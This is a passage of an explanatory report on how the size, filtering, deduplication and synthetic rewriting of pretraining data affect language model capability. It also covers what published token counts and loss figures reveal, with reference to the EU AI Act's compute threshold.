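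Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, used the same design in *The FineWeb Datasets* with models of 1.71 billion parameters. They trained two models on different random samples of each data set and averaged the scores to reduce the effect of chance. In total, they trained over 70 models, using about 80,000 hours on H100 chips. A small test takes much less compute. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) describes training runs for 1-billion-parameter models on 45 billion tokens that take about 48 hours on eight H100s.

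### Compute-equivalent gain

Test scores are hard to interpret on their own because a three-point improvement may be trivial on one test and large on another. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) proposed converting any improvement into the extra training compute that would have produced it, called the compute-equivalent gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) lets this gain vary with scale. If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and the new one needs C/f(C), the gain is f(C).

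Li and colleagues published four training runs that can serve as a worked example, each for a model with about 7 billion parameters. DCLM-Baseline is the data set the team built for DataComp-LM, and FineWeb-Edu is Hugging Face's selection of educational web pages.

| Data set | Training tokens | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 140 billion | 38.7 | 26.3 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 280 billion | 41.9 | 37.3 |
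| DCLM-Baseline | 140 billion | 44.1 | 38.3 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 280 billion | 48.9 | 50.8 |

With 140 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, or about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, the model beat one that had used twice the compute on FineWeb-Edu. The gain is therefore more than 2. Estimating how much more requires some extrapolation. Doubling the FineWeb-Edu tokens added 3.2 points on CORE, so at that rate the missing 2.2 points would take another 0.69 of a doubling:

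2^(1 + 2.2/3.2) ≈ 3.2

The same calculation with MMLU gives 2^(1 + 1.0/11.0) ≈ 2.1. Matching the CORE score of the 280-billion-token DCLM-Baseline run would take about 4.6 times the compute, and matching its MMLU score would take about 2.3 times. The MMLU figures are less reliable, because a score of 26.3% is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The gain for this one pair of data sets ranges from 2.1 to 4.6 depending on the test and the length of training, so a compute-equivalent gain is not very informative unless both are reported.

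*pretraining progress is mostly data*, an analysis on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, tested combinations of public model recipes and public data sets from 2019 to 2025, training models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Going from the 2019 data to the 2025 data made training 12.0 times as compute-efficient, compared with 3.7 times for the model recipes. If the data gain held at the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a model trained on the 2025 data with 8 × 10²³ FLOP would match one trained on the 2019 data at the threshold.

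Nobody has shown that it does hold there. The researchers warn that small models may benefit more from careful selection, that their tests are mostly easy multiple-choice questions, and that newer model designs may be valuable mainly because they make very large training runs possible. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also attributes much of the fall in the compute needed for a given capability to better data, drawing on an argument in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Epoch AI's best guess for the total fall is tenfold per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement about how much is due to data.

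### From web pages to training text

Developers usually prepare web text in five steps: extraction, rule-based filtering, deduplication, scoring with a classifier, and mixing with other sources. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists how many documents remained after each stage. The team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Rule-based filtering left 38.8 billion, deduplication left 9.7 billion, and the final mix included text from 3.15 billion.

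Extraction separates the text of a web page from its code, menus and cookie notices. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version of each page, but it still contains a lot of this clutter. Li and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on this text and on the output of two other extraction tools, applying the same filters each time. The models trained on Common Crawl's text had a CORE score of 20.7, while those trained on the other tools' output scored 24.1 and 24.5, a large improvement. Penedo and colleagues also found that better extraction helped.

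Next, simple rules remove pages from blocked sites, pages in unwanted languages, and pages with too many symbols or repeated lines. Penedo and colleagues tested the rules behind an older data set, C4. Requiring lines to end in punctuation helped most on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation, but it discarded about 30% of the tokens. To find rules that discarded less text, they compared a good and a bad sample of web text on over 50 statistics, then tested the 16 most promising rules. The best three together removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about one point.

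Rules can also discard good text. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) found in *Nemotron-CC*, an Nvidia project, that standard rules removed 18% of the tokens that a quality classifier had rated highly. When they exempted those documents from the rules, an 8-billion-parameter model's MMLU score rose from 54.1 to 57.5, with almost no change on other tests.

### Deduplication

Deduplication removes repeated text, which would otherwise use up training compute and encourage memorisation. Exact copies are easy to find. To find near-copies, software computes short fingerprints from each page's word sequences and treats pages with enough matching fingerprints as duplicates. In the Olmo 3 data, exact copies made up 67% of the documents that had passed the rules, and near-copies made up 23% of the rest.

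Removing more duplicates from training text does not always produce a better model. Penedo and colleagues first removed near-copies across all 96 of their Common Crawl snapshots, which cut 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion. Models trained on the result did hardly any better than models trained on the text with its duplicates. To find out why, the team took a snapshot from 2013 in which only 10% of the text had survived. They trained one model on the surviving text and another on the removed text, which they had first deduplicated within that snapshot. The model trained on the removed text did better. The surviving pages contained more adverts and incoherent lists of keywords, presumably because good pages stay online for years and turn up in many snapshots, while junk often appears only once.

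Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and gave much better results, matching RefinedWeb, a strong public data set of the time. The team attributes most of the benefit to removing pages with hundreds of thousands of copies, and says that removing the last few copies of an ordinary page can do harm. The Olmo 3 developers treat the number of copies as a weak sign of quality. They removed duplicates aggressively and then repeated their best documents, which fits the finding from scaling laws that repeating data a few times does little harm.

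Duplicates also inflate token counts. Su and colleagues estimate that DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens but only about 1 trillion unique ones, and that FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion but only 0.2 trillion unique ones. A provider that reported the larger number under Annex XIII would be accurate, but its model would have seen far fewer unique tokens.

### Classifiers and mixtures

After deduplication, a classifier scores each remaining document and developers keep the highest-scoring ones. Li and colleagues compared seven ways of selecting documents, using 1.4-billion-parameter models. Models trained on text without this step had a CORE score of 27.5. Ranking pages by how many others link to them lowered the score to 26.1, and asking a language model whether each page was useful raised it to 28.6. fastText, a simple classifier based on words and pairs of words, gave the highest score, 30.2.

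The examples used to train the classifier mattered even more. When the team kept the top 10% of documents, 7-billion-parameter models had a CORE score of 35.7 with Wikipedia as the classifier's examples of good text, and 41.0 with answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Keeping the top 20% with the better classifier lowered the score to 38.7.

For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3 70B to rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings and kept pages that scored at least 3, about 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. In a model with 1.71 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens, this filtering raised the score on MMLU from 33% to 37% and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. The model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens,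 while training on Matrix, the next-best public data set, took about 300 billion tokens to reach the same score.

Models trained on FineWeb-Edu became better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code, but worse at predicting general web pages and social media. Classifiers also make mistakes. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that Nvidia was already training a model on its newer data when its developers discovered that the quality classifiers had given high scores to translated adverts and small talk. Removing 10.6% of the tokens from that part of the data slightly improved accuracy.

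Finally, developers mix web text with books, papers, code and other sources. Whether this helps depends on the web text being replaced. Li and colleagues replaced a third of the web text with sources such as Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. The CORE score rose by 2.2 points when the web text came from C4 but fell by 1.2 when it came from DCLM-Baseline.

The Olmo 3 team chose the proportions of its training data by experiment. It trained many models with 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture of 3 billion tokens, and fitted equations that predict test performance from the proportions. It then searched for the best mixture that would not repeat any source more than about four to seven times. The resulting mixture used the available code about three times over and mathematical web pages about four and a half times, but only around half of the available web text.

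### The data sets that followed

Su and colleagues compared four data sets by training models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. The data set being tested supplied 73% of the tokens, and the other 27% were the same for every model.

| Data set | Total size (tokens) | Unique real tokens | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion | 0.2 trillion | 42.9 | 53.2 |
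| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 trillion | 1.0 trillion | 53.4 | 57.0 |
| Nemotron-CC | 6.3 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 53.0 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron-CC-HQ | 1.1 trillion | 0.6 trillion | 59.0 | 60.1 |

Every model here used the same compute and number of training tokens, yet their MMLU scores differ by up to 16 points. The smallest data set, a selection of Nvidia's best real and synthetic text, produced the best model. *Physics of Language Models* (November 2026), a study of model architectures, notes that the seven-point spread in the averages is larger than the improvement from its new component. For that reason, all 64 of its models were trained on Nemotron-CC-HQ.

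Progress on selecting real web text has since been slower. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports an average score of 48.07% after training on 200 billion tokens, 1.82 points above DCLM-Baseline. After 1 trillion tokens, the reported lead was 1.95 points. The approach also works in Portuguese. In *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a model trained on educational and synthetic text scored 46.0% on HellaSwag, compared with 38.3% for one trained on web pages rated as less educational.

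### Textbook models and what their scores showed

Developers can have a model write good training text instead of searching the web for it. Microsoft's phi series made this approach famous. Phi-1, released in 2023, had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 6 billion tokens of filtered code and web text, plus 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. It solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, and outscored some models many times its size.

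Critics suspected that the exercises were too similar to the test. Microsoft's researchers removed the exercises closest to HumanEval problems, over 40% of the total, and the retrained model still beat StarCoder, an open model with more than ten times as many parameters. This is good evidence against simple copying, but the synthetic text may still have taught the format and typical topics of the test better than it taught programming in general. Microsoft did not release the data, so outsiders could not settle the question by retraining the model. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular school arithmetic test, and found signs that Phi models had overfitted to the original. Phi-3 still solved most of the new problems.

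More recent work shows how much training on test-like questions could raise scores. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes how Nvidia generated questions and answers from the training portions of many public tests, but not the held-out portions, and added them to a continued training run of 100 billion tokens. The score on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, rose from 30.8 to 41.9, but MMLU-Pro rose only from 64.8 to 66.6 and mathematics scores barely changed. A model that had become much better at science in general would probably have improved more evenly. The Olmo 3 developers kept question-and-answer data out of the main pretraining stage, partly because it affects test results so strongly that it can make other data sources hard to compare.

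Both sides of the phi dispute therefore seem to have been partly right. Small models learn a great deal from purpose-written text, but their scores on familiar tests probably exaggerated how widely they could apply what they learned.

### Model collapse

A different worry is that models will deteriorate if they are trained on the output of other models. Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known version of this argument in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new data set, trained the next model on that output, and repeated the process for several generations. Each generation was worse than the last at predicting real text, a decline they called model collapse.

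Rare material disappears first. If one document in a thousand mentions a certain disease, a few hundred generated documents may not mention it at all, and a model trained on them cannot learn about it. That model's output is then even less varied. The effect was much weaker when the researchers kept 10% of the original text in the training data for every generation.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that collapse comes from replacing real data, and that adding synthetic data to it is much safer. They analysed a simple linear model in which each generation learns from data labelled by the one before. If every generation replaces the data, the error after n generations is n times the initial error. If the data accumulates, each new batch makes up a shrinking share of the total, and the error can never exceed this multiple of the initial one:

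1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + 1/4² + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

Small language models behaved similarly in the experiments. The result depends on developers keeping the original data and being able to recognise it, which becomes harder as generated text spreads across the web.

Accumulation limits the damage, but low-quality synthetic text can still do harm. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) includes tests on language models with 16 to 51 million parameters. Replacing 90% of the real text with the output of a weak model raised the loss, and the increase was greater for larger models at small and intermediate training budgets. Adding high-quality synthetic text to a fixed amount of real text consistently helped. These models are tiny, so the direction of the effects is more useful than their magnitude.

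### Rewriting the web

Most large-scale synthetic data now comes from models that rewrite web pages in formats such as encyclopedia articles, lists of questions and answers, or tutorials. The facts come mainly from the original page, so the rewriting model can be fairly small. Developers usually mix the rewritten text with real text.

Su and colleagues used a 12-billion-parameter model to produce 1.9 trillion tokens this way. Rewriting low-quality pages raised the average score of their 8-billion-parameter models from 52.5 to 54.0, though MMLU fell by about one point. In another experiment, they started with a dataset that repeated their best documents eight times. Replacing four of the repetitions with rewritten versions raised the average from 55.8 to 56.7. They did not check the rewritten text for accuracy, and they suggest that invented facts may explain some of the lower scores.

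Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of rewriting methods in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026). They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens, normally half rewritten and half real. Training on DCLM-Baseline gave a score of 13.8 on their scale. Rewriting pages as mathematical word problems gave 15.3, and rewriting them as tables, FAQs or tutorials also beat DCLM-Baseline. A rewriting model with 27 billion parameters did no better than one with 1 billion.

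In model-generated training data, variety seems to matter more than how closely the text follows instructions. Qwen 3, a Chinese model, followed the instructions for word problems perfectly, but 115 of the 1,000 outputs examined began with the same words. SmolLM2, a small open model, finished only 68% of its solutions but produced better training data. Rewriting low-quality text can also make it useful for training. A mixture of high-quality pages and rewritten low-quality pages scored 13.0, compared with 11.8 for high-quality pages alone.

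Training on tutorials alone gave a score of 12.3, and mixing in real web pages raised it to 14.3, mostly by restoring performance on tests of everyday language and common sense. Mixtures with 10% to 90% synthetic text all beat DCLM-Baseline, and the best had 60% to 80%. That range may be too high for general purposes, because the rewritten text often resembles the tests. The table format, for example, raised the score on one reading test by almost 19 points but lowered the HellaSwag score.

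### How much synthetic text is best

The latest evidence, from October 2026, points to a lower share for general text. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, charged the cost of rewriting to the training budget:

C = 6ND + 4N_r × R × D

As before, N is the trained model's parameter count and D is its number of training tokens. N_r is the rewriting model's parameter count, and R is the share of rewritten tokens. The rewriting model uses about two operations per parameter to read each token and another two to write one.

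The best share of rewritten text for predicting varied web text rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to a predicted 32% at 10²². The team tested this prediction by training 22-billion-parameter models on data that was 0%, 32%, 50% or 100% rewritten. The 32% model had the lowest loss, at 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for real text alone. The rewriting model had 1.7 billion parameters, so by the formula rewriting added about 1.6% to the training compute. This extra compute counts towards the AI Act's threshold under Recital 111, but so small an addition would rarely push a model over it.

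For mathematics and code, the best share of rewritten text reached 100%, probably because the rewriting model had learned from specialised data that the web text lacked. If so, some of the benefit was knowledge passed from one model to another. To test whether rewriting helps without a better-informed model, Roberts and colleagues ran a second experiment with only 5 billion tokens of real text. They trained the rewriting model on this text, made it the same size as the final model, and showed it just 1,000 rewritten documents from a stronger model. Training on the real text plus its rewrites still gave better results than the best run on real text alone at every size up to 3 billion parameters. A model can apparently learn more from a fixed set of facts when the training text states them in several ways.

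*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) estimates that, for 300-million-parameter models trained on 200 million real tokens, simple rewriting helps as much as having 1.48 times as much real data. For a method that also generates the reasoning behind a text, the estimate is 1.80 times.

There are reasons for caution about these results. The 22-billion-parameter runs had a budget of 10²² FLOP, which allows only about 75 billion tokens, or 3.4 per parameter, far below the usual 20. Rewriting helped less when Roberts and colleagues started from DCLM-Baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports average scores of 44.0, 44.1 and 43.9 for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a further 10 billion tokens of real text, synthetic text or both, respectively. Synthetic text seems most valuable when good real text is scarce or when a developer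 wants a particular skill.

### Larger models and longer training

Nearly all these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Li and colleagues tested ten selection methods at several scales to check whether small runs correctly predict how data sets rank in larger ones. Scores at 412 million and 6.9 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84, and scores at 2.8 and 6.9 billion had a correlation of 0.98. Small models are therefore a decent guide to somewhat larger ones, although with a correlation of 0.84 some methods could change rank. The largest scale in the contest uses 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, about 1/900 of the AI Act's threshold, and the rankings may not hold at the threshold.

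The best-understood cause of reversals is that heavy filtering leaves less data. DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu discard around 90% of their source text. A training run of 15 trillion tokens would have to go through DCLM-Baseline's 1 trillion unique tokens 15 times, so the best filter depends on the compute budget. Su and colleagues built the full Nemotron-CC for such long runs. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, about half of them from Nemotron-CC, scored 70.3 on MMLU, compared with 65.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B after the same number of tokens. But the two models' training methods also differed, and their average scores over ten tests were almost the same, at 64.7 and 64.2 respectively.

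Larger models might also need less filtering. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* suggests that a small model has to ration its capacity, while a large one can absorb a lot of mediocre text and still learn the useful parts. In the paper's experiments, models trained on The Pile, a varied collection that includes patents and medical papers, did worse than models trained on a much smaller set of popular web pages. The paper predicts that this order will reverse at larger scales, but does not test the prediction.

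When Li and colleagues removed text that matched MMLU questions from DCLM-Baseline, the score rose from 51.8 to 52.7. This suggests that contamination, meaning test questions that appear in the training data, explains little of the gains. Their tests are limited, however, because they cover mostly English. Models trained on DCLM-Baseline also do less well on code and mathematics, which the team attributes to its focus on language understanding. Most of the experiments stop after pretraining, although many recent gains in capability have come from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

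## What released models show about data size and capability

The training runs most relevant to the AI Act are far larger than any controlled experiment on data. Nobody outside the leading companies can afford to train a frontier model twice to compare two data sets, so evidence at that scale has to come from models already released. These models differ in data, design, size and later training, which makes it hard to tell which of these differences caused a gap in capability.

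### Published token counts

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, usually publish the number of tokens used in pretraining. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports 32 trillion tokens for the smaller model, Flash, and 33 trillion for the larger, Pro. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection, reports 23.8 trillion.

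The table compares these models with earlier ones. Most of the recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of their parameters at a time, so the third column gives the number used per token. The compute figures use the approximation C ≈ 6ND. The MMLU scores are mostly the developers' own and measure the models after pretraining.

| Model | Year | Parameters in use | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
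|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 43.9 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 67.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 85.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 87.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 79.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 85.5 |
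| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 87.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 87.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 90.1 |
| Beam | 2026 | 23.4 billion | 23.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | – |

Training token counts have grown about a hundredfold since GPT-3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining is estimated to have used 3% less compute than the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Later training also counts towards the threshold and may well have taken the model over it.

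The most capable models are missing from the table. OpenAI published a token count for GPT-3 but withheld it for GPT-4 in 2023, along with the model's size and training method, and has not published one for its flagship models since. Anthropic and Google do not publish token counts for Claude and Gemini. The closest Anthropic has come is *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a post by its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026). According to a Chinese news report on the post, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Outsiders cannot convert this into tokens without knowing the number of parameters. A run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, could train a model with 200 billion parameters on 42 trillion tokens, or one with 400 billion parameters on 21 trillion tokens.

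Published token counts are not strictly comparable either, because developers split text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* (2026), the report on a model designed partly for Korean, gives 12.5 trillion tokens using the developer's own tokenizer, which can merge several words into one token. The same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers in the report's comparison. A provider could therefore lower its reported data size by a sixth just by changing tokenizers. Counting bytes would avoid this problem.

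### How well token counts rank models

Over the whole period, models trained on more tokens are clearly better, but the relationship is much weaker among recent models. For the eight models since 2024 that have an MMLU score in the table, the rank correlation between tokens and score is about 0, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 means they are unrelated. Without Llama 4 Scout it rises to about 0.5, so the sample is too small for a precise figure. Compute predicts these eight scores no better, mainly because Llama 3.1 405B used by far the most and has the second-lowest score. MMLU is also an old test on which strong models score within a few points of each other.

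Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick show that token count alone can be a poor guide to capability. Both models use the same number of parameters on each token, and Meta trained Scout on almost twice as many tokens, yet Maverick scored six points higher. Maverick has 400 billion parameters in total, compared with Scout's 109 billion, and Meta trained it partly to imitate a larger model. Meta's token counts also include images and video as well as text.

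The two DeepSeek-V4 models are a cleaner comparison because they have the same developer, nearly the same amount of training data and very similar training methods. Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters in total and Flash has 284 billion. DeepSeek tested both under the same conditions after pretraining, and Pro did better on 22 of 24 tests. The gap was largest for factual recall. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, Pro scored 55.2 and Flash 30.1. On FACTS Parametric, which also tests what a model knows without looking anything up, the scores were 62.6 and 33.9. But on DROP, a reading test, Pro scored 88.7 and Flash 88.6.

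An official who looked only at the data would have no reason to treat these two models differently. DeepSeek attributes Flash's weaker knowledge to its smaller size, and says that Flash does about as well on reasoning tasks if given more time to think. The explanation about size is plausible because a model needs parameters to store rare facts, whereas a reading test supplies the facts in the passage. In an assessment of dangerous knowledge, the difference in recall could matter more than the similar scores on other tests.

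Flash also did better than the company's previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on 17 of the 24 tests, despite using about a third as many parameters on each token. *DeepSeek-V4* attributes this to better architecture, data and training together. Measuring how much the data contributed would require training runs that change one of these at a time.

Small models can also do well with few tokens. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes two models trained on 1.02 trillion tokens each. One came seventh of 17 models on an average of 40 tests, with about a twelfth of the median data of the competitors that disclose theirs. It scored within a point of Qwen3-4B, which was trained on about 36 trillion tokens. But a fifth of Vollmer's tokens came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked examples of the behaviour its developer wants. The model also passes each token through its layers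 twice. It did very well in mathematics but poorly at coding, following instructions and handling long texts, so its average score doesn't show how narrow its strengths are.

### Studies that compare many models

With enough models, researchers can use statistics to look for the effect of data. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto did so in 2024 with what they called observational scaling laws. They collected benchmark scores for about 100 public models rather than training their own. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so they could summarise the scores with a few underlying measures of capability. They then related a model's capability, S, to its training compute, C, in this way:

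S = θ_f × log C + ν_f

The subscript f is the model's family, such as Llama 2, whose members share a recipe but differ in size. θ_f is how much the family gains each time compute is multiplied by a given factor, and ν_f is its starting level. The equation fitted well within a family, so small models helped predict how larger ones would do on harder tests. Families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into capability.

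Better data would raise θ_f or ν_f, but so would a better architecture, optimiser or learning-rate schedule. The method therefore measures the combined effect of all these factors, and can isolate the effect of data only if two families differ in nothing else. It was designed to predict performance, and the cause of a family's advantage matters little for that purpose.

In 2024, Epoch AI researchers attempted a broader breakdown of the sources of progress in language models. They fitted scaling equations to over 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023, letting parameters and data become more effective each year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Growth in compute contributed even more to progress over the period. Their equation has a term for effective data,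 but a rise in that term could reflect either cleaner text or a training method that extracts more from the same text.

The experiment mentioned earlier, from *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), best separates the effects of data and model recipes. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two effects were largely independent, since adding them together explained 88% of the variation in scores. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain.

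This experiment mostly measures the effect of which text was chosen, not how much there was. The 2019 data set, OpenWebText, has only about 9 billion tokens, but that is enough even at the largest budget tested, 10¹⁹ FLOP, where a model trained with 20 tokens per parameter needs about 6 billion. At the AI Act's threshold, a model trained at the same ratio would have to repeat OpenWebText hundreds of times, and the size of newer data sets would itself be a large advantage.

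Multiplying the two gains gives a factor of about 44 in six years. Halving every eight months would give a factor of 2⁹, or 512. The confidence interval includes 44, since it extends to one halving every 14 months, which would give a factor of 35. There may also be a real difference, because Patel and Han's small models could not benefit from improvements that help only large ones.

Other estimates, mostly on forums, are higher. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* examines how quickly the training compute needed to match an earlier model's capability falls. In the comments, the rates for several capability levels range from a factor of 16 to a factor of 26 per year, and one commenter gives reasons to think the method overestimates progress. For example, later models often learn from the output of stronger ones, which reduces their own training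 compute, but someone still had to train the stronger model.

The post *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* tries to avoid that problem by comparing three model families, each with a fixed recipe, and finds a more than tenfold improvement without synthetic data or distillation. However, the comparison uses HellaSwag, and the FineWeb experiments showed that this test is unusually sensitive to how developers filter web text.

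### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Until November 2026, outsiders could only guess how pretraining had progressed at the leading companies. That month, *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the loss of OpenAI's base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model. The test text was OpenAI's own computer code, which is more predictable than web text, so these losses cannot be compared with Chinchilla's.

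*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the losses by release date, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. This is surprising, because under a scaling law each further reduction normally takes more compute or data than the last.

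OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a smaller extent to automation. It does not name data as a cause. Research could include better data, but OpenAI's explanation gives no basis for estimating how much data contributed. METR's lines don't either, because they relate loss only to time.

A less dramatic explanation, proposed by LessWrong user gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied the accumulated research and spare computing power within a few months. The drop would then look sudden partly because it was delayed. This explanation relies on outside estimates of when OpenAI trained its models, but it fits the long flat stretch in the data. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI, has raised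 the possibility that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the sample of held-out code is small.

Data can also affect the result directly because the test text is code. A model trained on more code will usually predict code better, whether or not it improves at anything else. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining of an open model, Kimi K2.5, on mostly code. The loss on the developer's own codebase fell steadily as training continued. Some of OpenAI's improvement could likewise come from a larger share of code in its data. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem for its oldest models, whose training data makes their ability to predict code a poor guide to their general capabilities.

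Microsoft has since tested its MAI-2 base model on the same code, with OpenAI's permission, and reported a loss of 0.819. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so the comparison is unusually direct. thezvi quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, as saying that other companies may need to report bits per byte, which does not depend on the tokenizer, and that the industry will need shared test sets. If companies did this, regulators could measure the combined effect of data size, data quality and everything else in pretraining without knowing the token count.

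### Training after pretraining

Pretraining loss misses a large part of what makes recent models capable. Kaplan, who also led the 2020 study of scaling laws, compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. IT之家 reports these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
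| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest pretraining loss by a clear margin but a lower score than o1 or o3. Three Claude Sonnet models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same pretraining loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Knowing the size and quality of the pretraining data could not have revealed that difference, because any effect they had would already show up in the loss.

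Broader comparisons show the same pattern. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four capability measures had sped up since 2023. The data were best explained by a separate trend for reasoning models, which learn to work through problems at length before answering. Their scores jumped once and then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Reasoning models also tend to be newer and to use more computation when answering, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

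Training compute can be a misleading measure of capability for the same reason. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 but got better results on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. It did so by putting more effort into later training, which needed a lot of high-quality data that takes time to design and collect. Much of this data is not included in published token counts, which describe pretraining data.

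Reinforcement learning also makes it unclear what should count as data, because the model learns from text that it generates during training rather than text collected beforehand. For Beam, Reflection generated more than 100 million rollouts, the model's own attempts at tasks, over four weeks. If an average attempt had 10,000 tokens, they would total a trillion tokens, about 4% of Beam's pretraining data. The value of this text also depends on the tasks and on how reliably software can check the answers, which a token count does not reflect. *Beam Model Technical Report* records that capabilities kept improving as Reflection spent more compute on reinforcement learning.

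Distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, can also obscure how much data a model depends on. A small model trained on a large model's answers gains some of what the large model learned from data the small one was not trained on. A provider could therefore truthfully report a modest token count for the small model. DeepSeek trains separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields, then trains one final model to imitate them all. The data behind that final model is fairly easy to trace because one company controls every step, but a developer that distills a competitor's model may not know what the competitor's data contained.

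Developers rarely publish what share of their training data comes from each source. *DeepSeek-V4* lists mathematics, code, web pages, scientific papers and other long documents among its sources and explains that DeepSeek filtered out mass-produced web text, but it does not give the share of each source. Two data sets of 33 trillion tokens could contain very different amounts of code or biology, and neither the total nor a comparison of models would show the difference.

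### Test questions in the training data

Comparisons between models depend on test scores, which can be too high if the questions or answers were in the training data. Developers usually look for this contamination by searching for long sequences of words that appear in both the training text and the test. This is difficult even for a careful developer. OpenAI tried to remove such overlaps from GPT-3's training data in 2020, but an error left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

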